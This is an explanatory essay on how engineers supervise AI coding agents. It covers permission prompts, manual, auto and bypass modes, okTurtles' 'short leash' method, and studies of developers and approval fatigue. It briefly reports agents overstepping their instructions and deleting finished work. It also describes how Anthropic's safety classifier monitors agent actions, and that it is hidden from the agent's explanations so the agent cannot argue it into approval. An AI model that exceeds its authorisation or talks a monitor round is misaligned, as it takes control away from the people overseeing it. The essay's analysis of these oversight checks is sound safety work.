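# Keeping AI coding agents on a short leash, and who answers for the code they write

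## Coding agents and how closely people supervise them

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a task described in plain language. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Early AI coding tools suggested the next few lines while a person typed. An agent can take a request such as "add a refund button", find the files involved, change them and test the result while the person does something else. Engineers disagree about how closely to supervise this work. Some read each change before allowing the agent to make it, some read only the finished work, and some read none of it and either rely on automatic checks or don't check it at all.

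### What an agent does in one cycle

An agent is built around a language model, which by itself can only produce text. A surrounding program, the harness, gives it tools. The model writes a request to open a file or run a command, the harness carries it out, and the output goes back to the model as text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the example of fixing failing tests. Claude Code might run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. If a test still fails, it starts another round from the new error message. The model chooses each step based on the last result rather than following a preset order, and a single request can lead to dozens of steps.

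A person can step in after a coding agent chooses an action and before it acts. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness stops before each file edit or shell command and shows a permission prompt, which the user accepts or rejects. The cycle is read, propose, edit, run, observe, repeat, and the person decides between "propose" and "edit". In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions, acting as an automatic check that blocks actions it rates as risky. Current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode unless the user changes the setting. Bypass mode drops the prompts altogether. Its command-line flag contains the word "dangerously", and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the mode unsafe in most situations.

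Two technical limits matter to anyone supervising an agent. The model works from a context window, a limited amount of text that includes the conversation, files and command output. When the window fills up, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit an early instruction such as "leave the billing tables alone". Undo also covers only some of an agent's actions. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a supervisor can reverse a bad edit with a keystroke or two, but these copies don't cover changes to a remote database or a live deployment.

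### From a diff to production

If anyone reads an agent's changes, they usually read a diff, which shows the lines added, removed or altered, typically in green and red. Once the change looks right, the engineer or the agent saves it as a commit, a version of the code they can return to later. Commits collect on a separate branch until someone opens a pull request, which proposes adding them all to the team's shared code. Opening the pull request normally starts the automatic tests. Colleagues read the diff and comment, and someone approves and merges it. The team then deploys the merged code, often first to staging, a copy of the system for trials, and then to production, the live system that customers use.

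Agents can now do most of this process. Osmani's *My LLM coding workflow going into 2026* (2026) describes background agents that copy a project to a cloud machine, do the task there and return a pull request whose tests already pass. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic updates Claude Code with desktop features*, Claude Code can watch an open pull request, fix problems the tests find and merge it once they pass. Anthropic was already using its AI reviewer on nearly every pull request when it released the tool to customers, but its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call".

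*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani) explains that code review worked because senior engineers happened to read code faster than juniors could write it. Agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to Willison (2026), who cites the company's account of rebuilding its version control. A company could not plausibly assign enough reviewers to read 30,000 diffs a day carefully.

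### One task under four degrees of supervision

A real bug shows what each degree of supervision can catch. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, built a small app called MenuGen that takes a photo of a restaurant menu and makes pictures of the dishes. Users log in with Google and pay through Stripe, a payment service. The agent's code matched each payment to an account by email address, which looks sensible but fails for the many people who use different addresses for Google and for paying. The code should have matched them by a permanent user ID. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which an AI model drafted from an interview and Karpathy read before posting, presents the bug as a case where a person's judgment had to overrule the agent's. Suppose four engineers each give an agent the task "when a payment arrives, add the credits to the buyer's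 account" and supervise it differently.

An engineer can read every diff before the agent applies it. Suppose the agent proposes about ten lines, including an account lookup by email, and the harness pauses for approval. The engineer remembers that the addresses can differ, rejects the edit and tells the agent to use the user ID. The faulty line never reaches the file, so no other code comes to depend on it. But the engineer has to be there for the whole session and has to notice the error. An email lookup looks reasonable, and a tired engineer could easily approve it at the fortieth prompt.

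When the reviewer reads only the finished pull request, the agent works alone for half an hour and delivers the lookup, a receipt page, a refund function and a set of tests. The reviewer may spot the mismatch more easily than the engineer at the prompts, because the login code and the payment code are now visible side by side, but it is one line in several hundred. If the reviewer does find it, the refund function also needs rewriting because it relies on the same mistake.

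An engineer who relies on tests doesn't read the code and only checks that the tests pass. If the agent invented one test customer with one email address, the tests pass and the bug ships. A test customer with two addresses would expose the bug immediately, and again in any later version that had it. Somebody still has to think of that customer, which takes the same knowledge that the engineer at the prompts needed, but only one person needs it, once, in advance.

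Developers can rely heavily on tests that exist before the agent starts. Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The change was more than a million lines, too many for anyone to read in that time. According to Willison (2026), Sumner's confidence came largely from an existing test suite with a million assertions, along with AI reviewers assigned to find faults. Developers building a new payment feature would not already have a test suite like this for it.

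**Reading nothing.** Vibe coding means accepting an agent's code because it seems to work, without reading it. Karpathy coined the term in 2025, and MenuGen was a vibe-coded project. An engineer working this way buys some credits with a personal account, where both addresses happen to be the same, sees them arrive and ships the feature. The engineer first learns of the problem when a customer writes to say they paid and got nothing. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) has no objection to vibe coding a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner, but calls it "grossly irresponsible" for software that other people use. The careful professional alternative is now mostly called "agentic engineering".

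Developers who don't read their agents' code can still check it in other ways. At Spawn, an online game whose players reshape the world by typing requests, agents change the live code and ship to production hourly. The agents also read the error logs and bug reports, and the company says it can reverse a broken change in 30 seconds. Willison found it hard to imagine using this method on software with higher stakes. Half a minute of broken code does little harm in a game, but reversing the code will not by itself fix a payment system that has lost track of who paid.

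Few engineers supervise agents equally closely on every job. Karpathy has described an "autonomy slider", which a person adjusts to the difficulty of the job, and much of the recent change has been towards more autonomy. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a sequence in which the user first hands over checking the work, then deciding when it is finished, then deciding when to start, and finally writing the request.

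### Where the leash comes from

The leash image also goes back to Karpathy, who described in a spring 2025 post how he worked on code he "actually and professionally" cared about, as opposed to vibe code. *Coding with LLMs* (Grady, 2025) reproduced the text on 2 May. Karpathy loaded the relevant files into the model, described one small change, and asked for a few possible approaches before asking for any code. He then had the model draft one approach, read the draft slowly with the documentation open, tested it and committed it. He wanted to keep "a very tight leash" on the model, which he described as an over-eager junior intern savant who knows everything about software and bluffs constantly.

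About a month later, the image reached a much bigger audience through Karpathy's (2025) keynote *Software Is Changing (Again)* at AI Startup School, a San Francisco event attended by many students. His reason there had more to do with throughput than with character. A model can produce a 1,000-line diff instantly, but a person still has to check it for bugs and security holes, so the person is the bottleneck and the extra speed doesn't help. Small changes keep the cycle of generating and checking fast.

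Karpathy then let agents do much more of his own coding. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote 80 percent of his code by hand in November 2025 and that agents were doing 80 percent of the work by December. He kept one part of the old advice. According to the 2026 summary, serious engineers still inspect diffs, and a person can outsource thinking but not understanding.

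In July 2026 okTurtles, a donation-funded group that works on security-critical software, gave the name "short leash" to its own method, in which a professional developer reads the diff in every permission prompt, refuses changes freely, commits after each subtask and reviews all the work at the end. Karpathy had used the leash in 2025 mainly to mean the size of the request, while okTurtles uses it to mean the permission prompt, where a person can still refuse a change. Within weeks, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans, so new Claude Code users now have to switch to manual mode to get those prompts.

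### What the two sides disagree about

okTurtles argues that continuously reading the code is the only way to maintain both its quality and one's understanding of it. It says that someone who runs a dozen agents in parallel will find it "humanly impossible" to know the resulting codebase, and will discover the agents' mistakes only when using the software. Supporters of automatic checking reply that people are bad at reviewing agents' work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company suspects they do so out of habit. Its engineers have also called "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wants to hold Claude's code to a higher standard than human code, using tests, automated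 reviews, and fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs to try to make it fail.

Anthropic sells the agent and gains when customers leave it running, so there is reason to be somewhat cautious about its figures. The worry about fatigue does not depend on those figures, since people who have seen hundreds of cookie banners tend to click through them without reading.

The two sides partly defend different things. A test can catch the email bug but won't teach an engineer how the payment code works. Reading the code does teach that, though it is an unreliable way to catch the bug. Willison has seen the appeal of both. In February, Willison (2026) described prompting whole features without reviewing them, which worked surprisingly well until the projects became hard to reason about. By May, Willison had nonetheless stopped reading every line of production code, and called this a "normalization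 of deviance", the habit of skipping a safeguard because nothing bad happened last time. Osmani's position has also shifted. In January 2026, while at Google, Osmani advised reviewing code line by line and merging only what one understands. By October, Osmani had co-written the Claude Code team's remark about the imprecise proxy.

### Cause, accountability and liability

When the email bug reaches production and customers lose money, people will ask whose fault it is. That involves three separate questions, each of which can have a different answer.

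The failure had several causes, and software can be a cause just as a person can. The agent wrote the line, the engineer's request left out the fact about the two addresses, nobody wrote the test that would have exposed the error, and perhaps a manager had decided that payment code needed no reviewer.

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, and only a person or an organisation can have it. Willison illustrates this by comparing an agent with another team in the same company. An engineer can use that team's image-resizing service without reading its code because the team has a reputation to lose, which Claude Code does not. Osmani drew the usual conclusion for the individual: "I remain the accountable engineer." Accountability tends to come with a role and to exist before anything breaks, so a team lead may have to answer for a change they never saw.

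Liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone for harm, and it depends on contracts and statutes. The company that took the customers' money would ordinarily owe them a refund, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the line of code. The engineer may be reprimanded but owe the customers nothing.

"The AI wrote it" is therefore a statement about cause, and it does not answer the other two questions. An engineer who approves a permission prompt becomes part of the cause too, but whether the engineer should also answer for the result depends on what a person could realistically have noticed in that diff, given the time of day and how many others came before it.

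## A short-leash session step by step

How much a person can notice in a diff depends partly on how the work is presented to them. In okTurtles' short-leash method, the engineer decides on a few lines at a time, with the plan fresh in mind and a saved version to fall back on. The developer behind it, who maintains a modified copy of the coding agent Crush, says the method came from more than a year of trying out agents. Most of the steps are familiar, but it is demanding to do all of them every time.

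### Planning the work and splitting it up

Suppose an online shop lets customers reset a forgotten password by email. A prankster could submit the form a thousand times and flood a customer's inbox, so an engineer sets out to limit reset requests.

The engineer first asks the agent to find the reset code, explain how it works and propose a plan, without editing anything. okTurtles includes this step, as do the people it criticises, who plan before letting their agents work on their own. Osmani has the model ask questions until the requirements and awkward cases are clear, then saves the answers as a written specification. He calls this "waterfall in 15 minutes", a name borrowed from another developer (waterfall is the old practice of designing a whole system before coding any of it). In the shop's case, the questions would show that the original request left out what to count. The engineer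 settles on a limit of five emails an hour to any one account. The engineer also limits each visitor to 20 requests an hour, because an attacker could otherwise work through a list of accounts.

okTurtles then breaks the task into steps and has the agent track them with a "skill", a reusable set of instructions. The shop's plan might have four subtasks, each with its own tests:

1. Add a database table that records reset requests.
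2. Write the function that checks both limits.
3. Call that function from the reset page before the email goes out.
4. Show a message to anyone who has reached a limit.

It also helps to write down where the job stops. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how developers supervise agents, quotes a developer who writes a one-line "definition of done" before the agent starts, requiring that a particular test pass and that nothing outside a particular file change. If the agent then proposes to tidy up the login page too, the developer has an easy reason to refuse.

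### Reading, refusing and saving

The engineer keeps bypass mode off. okTurtles bans it under its nickname, "YOLO" mode, and the same reasoning rules out auto mode. Permission prompts stop dangerous commands, but in this method their main purpose is to have the engineer read the code, which a classifier can't do for the engineer. The engineer also stays at the desk while the agent works, rather than letting it run "while you play video games", as okTurtles puts it.

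For the first subtask, the agent proposes a dozen lines that create the table. The engineer reads and accepts them, the tests pass, and the engineer commits.

In the second subtask, the agent writes the check on visitors and identifies each visitor by the connection's network address. The code is tidy and would work on the engineer's laptop. But the shop runs behind a load balancer, a machine that receives all the traffic and passes it on to the servers, so in production every request arrives from the same address. The function would count all the shop's customers as one visitor, and after the 20th request in any hour, nobody could reset a password.

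The engineer denies the edit and types: "No. Every request reaches us through the load balancer, so this treats all customers as one visitor. Use the original address that the load balancer adds to the request, and ignore that field if the request came from anywhere else. Add a test with two visitors behind the load balancer." The message contains the missing fact, the replacement and a way to check it. The instruction to ignore the field matters because an attacker who could write anything there would look like a new visitor each time. If the engineer only refused the edit, the agent would have to guess why, and it might well raise the limit from 20 to 2,000 and propose otherwise identical code.

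The software consultancy INNOQ advises against redirecting an agent that has gone wrong, because the faulty attempt stays in the context window and the model keeps building on it. It recommends ending the session, deleting the code and starting again with a better prompt. Park and colleagues found a similar complaint among developers on Reddit, one of whom described an agent that "starts building on its own previous assumptions" over successive fixes. Refusing a proposed change at the prompt avoids part of this problem because the bad code never enters the file, but the proposal stays in the conversation. Redirecting seems right when the agent lacked a fact, as it did here. If it has the fact and proposes the same mistake again, starting a new session is probably quicker than explaining again.

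The engineer accepts the corrected function and commits again. okTurtles wants a commit after every subtask because agents sometimes delete finished work, and it reports seeing Opus, one of Anthropic's models, do this. Osmani compares commits to save points in a game, and adds that if an agent makes five changes and something breaks, the engineer can tell which change caused it if each has its own commit. INNOQ thinks each commit should hold an amount of work that a person can comprehend, which once took two or three hours to program and may take 15 minutes with an agent.

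After the fourth subtask, the engineer reviews the whole change. okTurtles uses an AI reviewer to catch common mistakes and requires the engineer who submits the work to read it line by line, as if somebody else had written it. In the shop's case, this review turns up a leak. The table from the first subtask records requests only for accounts that exist, and the message from the fourth appears only when a limit has been reached. Anyone can therefore submit an email address six times and learn from the message whether its owner is a customer. Each diff looked fine on its own because the leak is visible only when someone reads the first and last together.

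### Why small steps help

Say a job takes 20 steps and each has a 5% chance of containing an error. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is 36%. Now suppose the engineer checks each step, catches a share *c* of the errors and fixes those. An error then survives any given step with probability 0.05 × (1 − *c*), and the chance of a flawless job is

(1 − 0.05 × (1 − *c*))²⁰

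| Share of errors caught at each step | Chance that an error survives a step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| 20% | 4% | 44% |
| 80% | 1% | 82% |

The 5% error rate is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for other small rates. An attentive reader more than doubles the chance of an error-free result, while a reader who catches one error in five does little better than someone who never looks.

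The formula gives the same 82% for an engineer who lets the agent run to the end and then reads everything once, provided they still catch 80% of the errors. Small steps probably help for two other reasons. The first is that they may raise the catch rate, since people spot a mistake more easily in ten lines than in several hundred. INNOQ describes a vibe-coding experiment that left one of its developers with more code than they could take in at one sitting. The agent identified three separate features in the code, but there were five. Sorting them out by hand took the developer all the time that the agent had saved.

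The second candidate is the amount of repair work. If every later step builds on the faulty one, an error that the engineer finds only at the end spoils between one and 20 steps, or 10.5 on average, compared with one step if the engineer finds it at the prompt for that step.

More prompts are also more likely to tire the engineer. If the engineer catches 80% of errors in the first ten steps but only 20% in the last ten, the chance of a flawless job drops from 82% to 60%.

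All of this assumes that errors occur independently and that missing one doesn't affect the chance of missing another. In real sessions, errors often share a cause, such as a misunderstanding of the task. In an extreme case, one job in 20 might be wrong at every step and the other 19 perfect. The error rate per step would still be 5%, but 95% of jobs would come out flawless instead of 36%. Missed errors can also share a cause. An engineer who didn't know about the load balancer would have approved the faulty function both at the prompt and in the final review.

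Errors may also become more common as a session goes on. INNOQ warns of "context rot", a decline in the model's performance as its context window fills up. If the error rate were 5% per step for the first ten steps and 10% for the last ten, an unchecked 20-step job would come out right only 21% of the time. Starting a new session for each subtask should help, whether or not anyone reads the diffs.

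### How experienced developers supervise agents

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers for 45 minutes each as they used agents on tasks of their own choosing, and surveyed another 99. The 13 had three to 25 years of professional experience. All 13 controlled the implementation to some degree. Nine, all working on things they knew well, reviewed every change the agent made. Three others were doing unfamiliar work and didn't necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour instead, and two of them refused software packages the agent tried to install. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the codebase.

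The developers kept their requests small, with a median of 1.8 steps per prompt, even when their plans were long. Each participant's largest prompt or plan had between 43 and 917 words (median 189) and between two and 71 steps (median four). The two developers whose plans had 70 steps or more never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Another developer wrote out three steps for a feature that let users score annotations, then ended the prompt by telling the agent to do only the first.

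The survey answers suggest why. Respondents thought agents suited small, simple tasks, by 33 mentions to one. The count was 23 to five against agents being able to produce finished code in one go, without anyone changing or checking it. Nobody thought agents could replace human decisions. Five respondents to two considered agents unsuitable for security-critical code, which would make it doubtful whether to give an agent even the shop's modest reset limit.

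This is decent evidence that careful supervision was common among experienced developers in the autumn of 2025, but no evidence that it worked, because Huang and colleagues didn't compare the resulting code with anything. People may also read diffs more carefully when two researchers are watching on Zoom. The survey went to 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 249 replied, so the 99 usable answers come from people unusually interested in AI. The term "control" also covered a wide range of practices. Thirty-one respondents mentioned using several agents, which okTurtles probably wouldn't call a short leash.

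The models have also changed a lot since then. One respondent had already noticed that newer models could handle larger tasks, whereas a few months earlier "you had to break down tasks to be pretty small".

Park and colleagues give a more recent picture. They started from a theory of "human supervisory control" that Sheridan developed for people in charge of automated systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan's supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine what to do, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents, asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervised, and ended up with seven stages:

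- **Plan:** set the goal, the limits and the test of success.
- **Monitor:** watch the agent while it works.
- **Wait:** leave it running and do something else.
- **Review:** inspect the finished work.
- **Teach:** tell the agent what to correct.
- **Manual Fix:** correct it by hand.
- **Update Assets:** record lessons in instruction files that the agent will read next time.

Two differences from Sheridan's scheme matter for keeping an agent on a short leash. Initial teaching is now mostly part of planning, because an agent, unlike an autopilot, can follow a plan in plain language. Waiting has become a separate stage. One participant used the time to plan the next task, and another said "I just watch YouTube". The okTurtles method allows no waiting stage, and it moves much of the reviewing into the monitoring stage, because the engineer judges each change before the agent makes it.

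Developers on Reddit seem to be moving away from close monitoring. Park and colleagues studied 102 threads, with 12,912 comments, started between May and August 2026 on three developer forums. They found people putting more effort into planning so that they could spend less on watching and correcting. Some reported leaving agents to run for days. In a first batch of 30 threads, the researchers marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned reviewing finished work, 204 planning and only 73, or about 7%, monitoring, the central activity of the short-leash method. The number of passages doesn't measure how much time developers spend on each activity, and people may simply have less to say about watching an agent.

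Park and colleagues leave open whether heavier planning is a better use of an engineer's time than reading every prompt, or just more pleasant. They propose testing whether effort in planning reduces later correction. A plan would have protected the shop only if it had mentioned the load balancer.

### The method's own claims

okTurtles promises "Fable-beating results" even from weaker models, Fable being Anthropic's leading family of public models. It reports no measurements to support this, no count of defects and no task done both ways. The test would be easy enough to describe. Experts would do similar tasks, some on a short leash with a cheap model and some by letting Fable work alone, and reviewers who didn't know which was which would look for faults. Until someone runs it, the promise is one experienced developer's impression. It is an informed impression, from someone who has built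 AI review tools, but developers who run a dozen agents at once have impressions too.

The method is also only for professional developers. The post addresses the few experts who "outclass" every frontier model in their own field, so its promise is less surprising than it sounds. If an expert is better than Fable and rejects whatever they would not have written, the result should be better than Fable's, and most of the credit would belong to the expert. Someone who writes worse code than the model gets much less from the prompts, since they will accept errors they can't recognise and may reject correct changes. As models improve, fewer people will outclass them, although someone can know less than a model about programming in general and still know more about their own workplace.

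okTurtles gives a reason for expecting experts to keep their lead, which is that models "are not able to think beyond their training data". That was a bold thing to write in July 2026 and it looks wrong now. In November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had ever found one.

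okTurtles also makes a weaker claim that is better supported, that agents produce worse code in niche areas with few examples to learn from. Even a model capable of original mathematics may not know how a particular company arranged its servers. Some of Huang and colleagues' respondents had similar trouble. Mentions of agents as unsuitable outnumbered mentions of them as suitable by 17 to three for existing or legacy code, and by 15 to two for business logic and other work requiring specialist knowledge.

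### Whether the model or the reader limits task size

In early 2025 an engineer had to keep requests small because the model would fail at large ones. The best-known measure of how far this has changed is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

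*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, but the doubling time barely changed. Even 12 hours of expert work is far more than anyone can take in at a permission prompt.

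Cutting a task very finely may not help the model much. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily for longer ones. If the same holds for the pieces of a single job, an engineer who cuts a half-hour task into three-minute prompts is helping the person who reads the code more than the agent that writes it.

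On this evidence, the reader is now the tighter limit, at least for tasks with a clear right answer. There are two large reservations, and the first is reliability, because an agent working at its 50% horizon fails half the time. If failures arrive at a constant rate, much as in the 20-step sum, a 27-hour horizon at 50% shrinks to just under nine hours at 80% reliability and to 23 minutes at 99%. This calculation is rough, and Fithian's flat stretch is a reason not to trust it for short tasks. Still, a shop that wants 99% reliability from an unchecked agent should probably give it tasks measured in minutes.

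The other reservation is that METR's coding tasks are cleaner than most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that the 80%-success horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, double the share in March. Success varied widely around that average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding for inference software, which runs finished models.

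Work that depends on judgment is even harder for agents. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of those evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

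The shop's reset limit would take an engineer perhaps a few hours, and a current agent could very likely write all four subtasks in one go. Most of the code would be right, and the engineer could reasonably let the agent do the table and the message without stopping. But getting the check on visitors right depends on a fact about the servers that might not appear in the code. A better model might think to ask about it. Until engineers can count on that, it makes sense to use smaller steps and a shorter leash for the parts the agent knows less about.

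## Approving each action before it runs

An engineer chooses a permission mode to set how often an agent must stop and ask for approval. In Claude Code, a keyboard shortcut changes the mode mid-session. The shop's engineer could let the agent write the database table without interruption, then go back to approving every change when it reaches the check on visitors.

### What a person sees in each mode

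In manual mode, the agent can read the project's files and run simple look-up commands without asking, but most other actions bring up a prompt. Anthropic's documentation shows one for running a project's tests. It contains a short description, the exact command and four answers: yes, yes and don't ask again for commands like this, yes and switch to auto mode, and no. If the user answers no and types a reason, the agent takes it into account and continues, but without a reason it stops. For changes to files, the user needs to see the diff, and okTurtles tells developers to pick an agent that shows it in the prompt.

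Choosing "Don't ask again" creates an allow-rule, a standing permission for every command that fits a pattern. Claude Code saves rules for shell commands and applies them in later sessions on the same project, whereas permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Users can also write deny-rules, which block an action in every mode, and ask-rules, which force a prompt. Claude Code checks deny-rules first, then ask-rules, then allow-rules, and applies the first one that matches, so a narrow permission can't make an exception to a broad ban. A lecture at UT Austin recommends starting with permission to read and search, a ban on obviously disastrous actions, and prompts for most others. It advises students to add further permissions one at a time, when a prompt annoys them and they can explain why skipping it is safe.

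Rules only help if people can decide in advance what they want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving decisions to an AI reviewer. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so the decisions came back to them during the day, and a person explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

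| Mode | What the agent does without asking | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files and runs read-only commands | Answers a prompt before most edits and other commands |
| Accept edits | Also edits files in the project folder | Answers prompts for most other commands and reads the diff afterwards |
| Plan | Explores the code and writes a plan, without editing it | Approves the plan or sends it back |
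| Auto | Anything the rules and the classifier allow | Gets a notice when the classifier blocks something |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | Watches, or does something else |

The classifier in auto mode is a second AI model. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic found that an agent could otherwise argue it into a bad decision. In Anthropic's original tests, a quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage that rechecked flagged actions cut the figure to 0.4%. The second stage also let through more of the dangerous actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier by default blocks deployments to production, mass deletion of cloud storage, and merging a pull request that no human has approved. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job.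 After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts come back.

A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will enforce it. The limit lasts only while the message remains in the context window, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

Bypass mode has no classifier. Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated environment, such as a container without internet access, where the agent can't damage the user's machine. The first time someone starts an interactive session in this mode, they see a dialog prompt to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks.

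### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared its classifier with people answering permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

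The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other cells in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
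| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, though they would be expected to catch about 16 if the two made their mistakes independently. Some of the commands were probably hard for anyone to recognise, so a person clicking through prompts is a poor backup when the classifier misses one.

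Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The difference is probably due to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it.

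The setting may explain more, because the testers were working on someone else's code in a test environment, where deleting a database would have no consequences for them. An engineer at work knows which database is real and who would be angry if it were deleted, and so would probably catch more than 13.6%. The study doesn't show how much more, but even four times the testers' rate would be only 54%.

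It also matters that Anthropic sells the winning product and set the task. The classifier was built to spot dangerous commands, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to judge than one that is dangerous only because of what the user meant. An earlier version of the classifier missed nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using cases where it was deliberately unclear what the user had authorised, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

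Willison accepted the main conclusion, that a classifier works better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. His caution about those claims seems right, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for Anthropic's commercial interest to explain, and people who approve prompts in a hurry are a weak defence against dangerous commands.

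### What the usage data can show

Anthropic's figures from real sessions are harder to interpret. The 97% approval rate, up from the 93% it reported when it introduced auto mode, doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. Anthropic concedes that most are probably routine. Measuring attention requires knowing how often users refuse the requests they should refuse, which the experiment was designed to measure.

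Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people look at plans more closely. They may well do so, but the gap could also arise because a plan contains many decisions. If a plan has 16 decisions and the user objects to each of them 3% of the time, the user would reject 39% of plans while paying no more attention to each decision than to an ordinary prompt. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way of improving it, because the option reads "No, keep planning" and invites the user to say what should change.

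A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written their own allow-rules for shell commands, many broad enough to permit almost anything. These figures support Anthropic's case better than the approval rate does, because they show what many people do when they get tired of prompts. Without a classifier, these users may realistically have no check at all. But the figures don't show how much of the bypassing is reckless, since some of those sessions presumably ran in isolated containers, as Anthropic recommends.

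The last comparison covers actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had an AI model grade each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The severity scale ran from 0, for a reversible change to local files, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode's rate was lower at every level of severity.

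Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose those systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, and 63 in each group contained serious harm. The rate would be 6.3% for manual sessions and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Anthropic would need to report harm as a share of all sessions, or of all work done, to rule this out. Auto mode was also optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have been doing different work. The result fits the experiment, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

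### Why attention runs out

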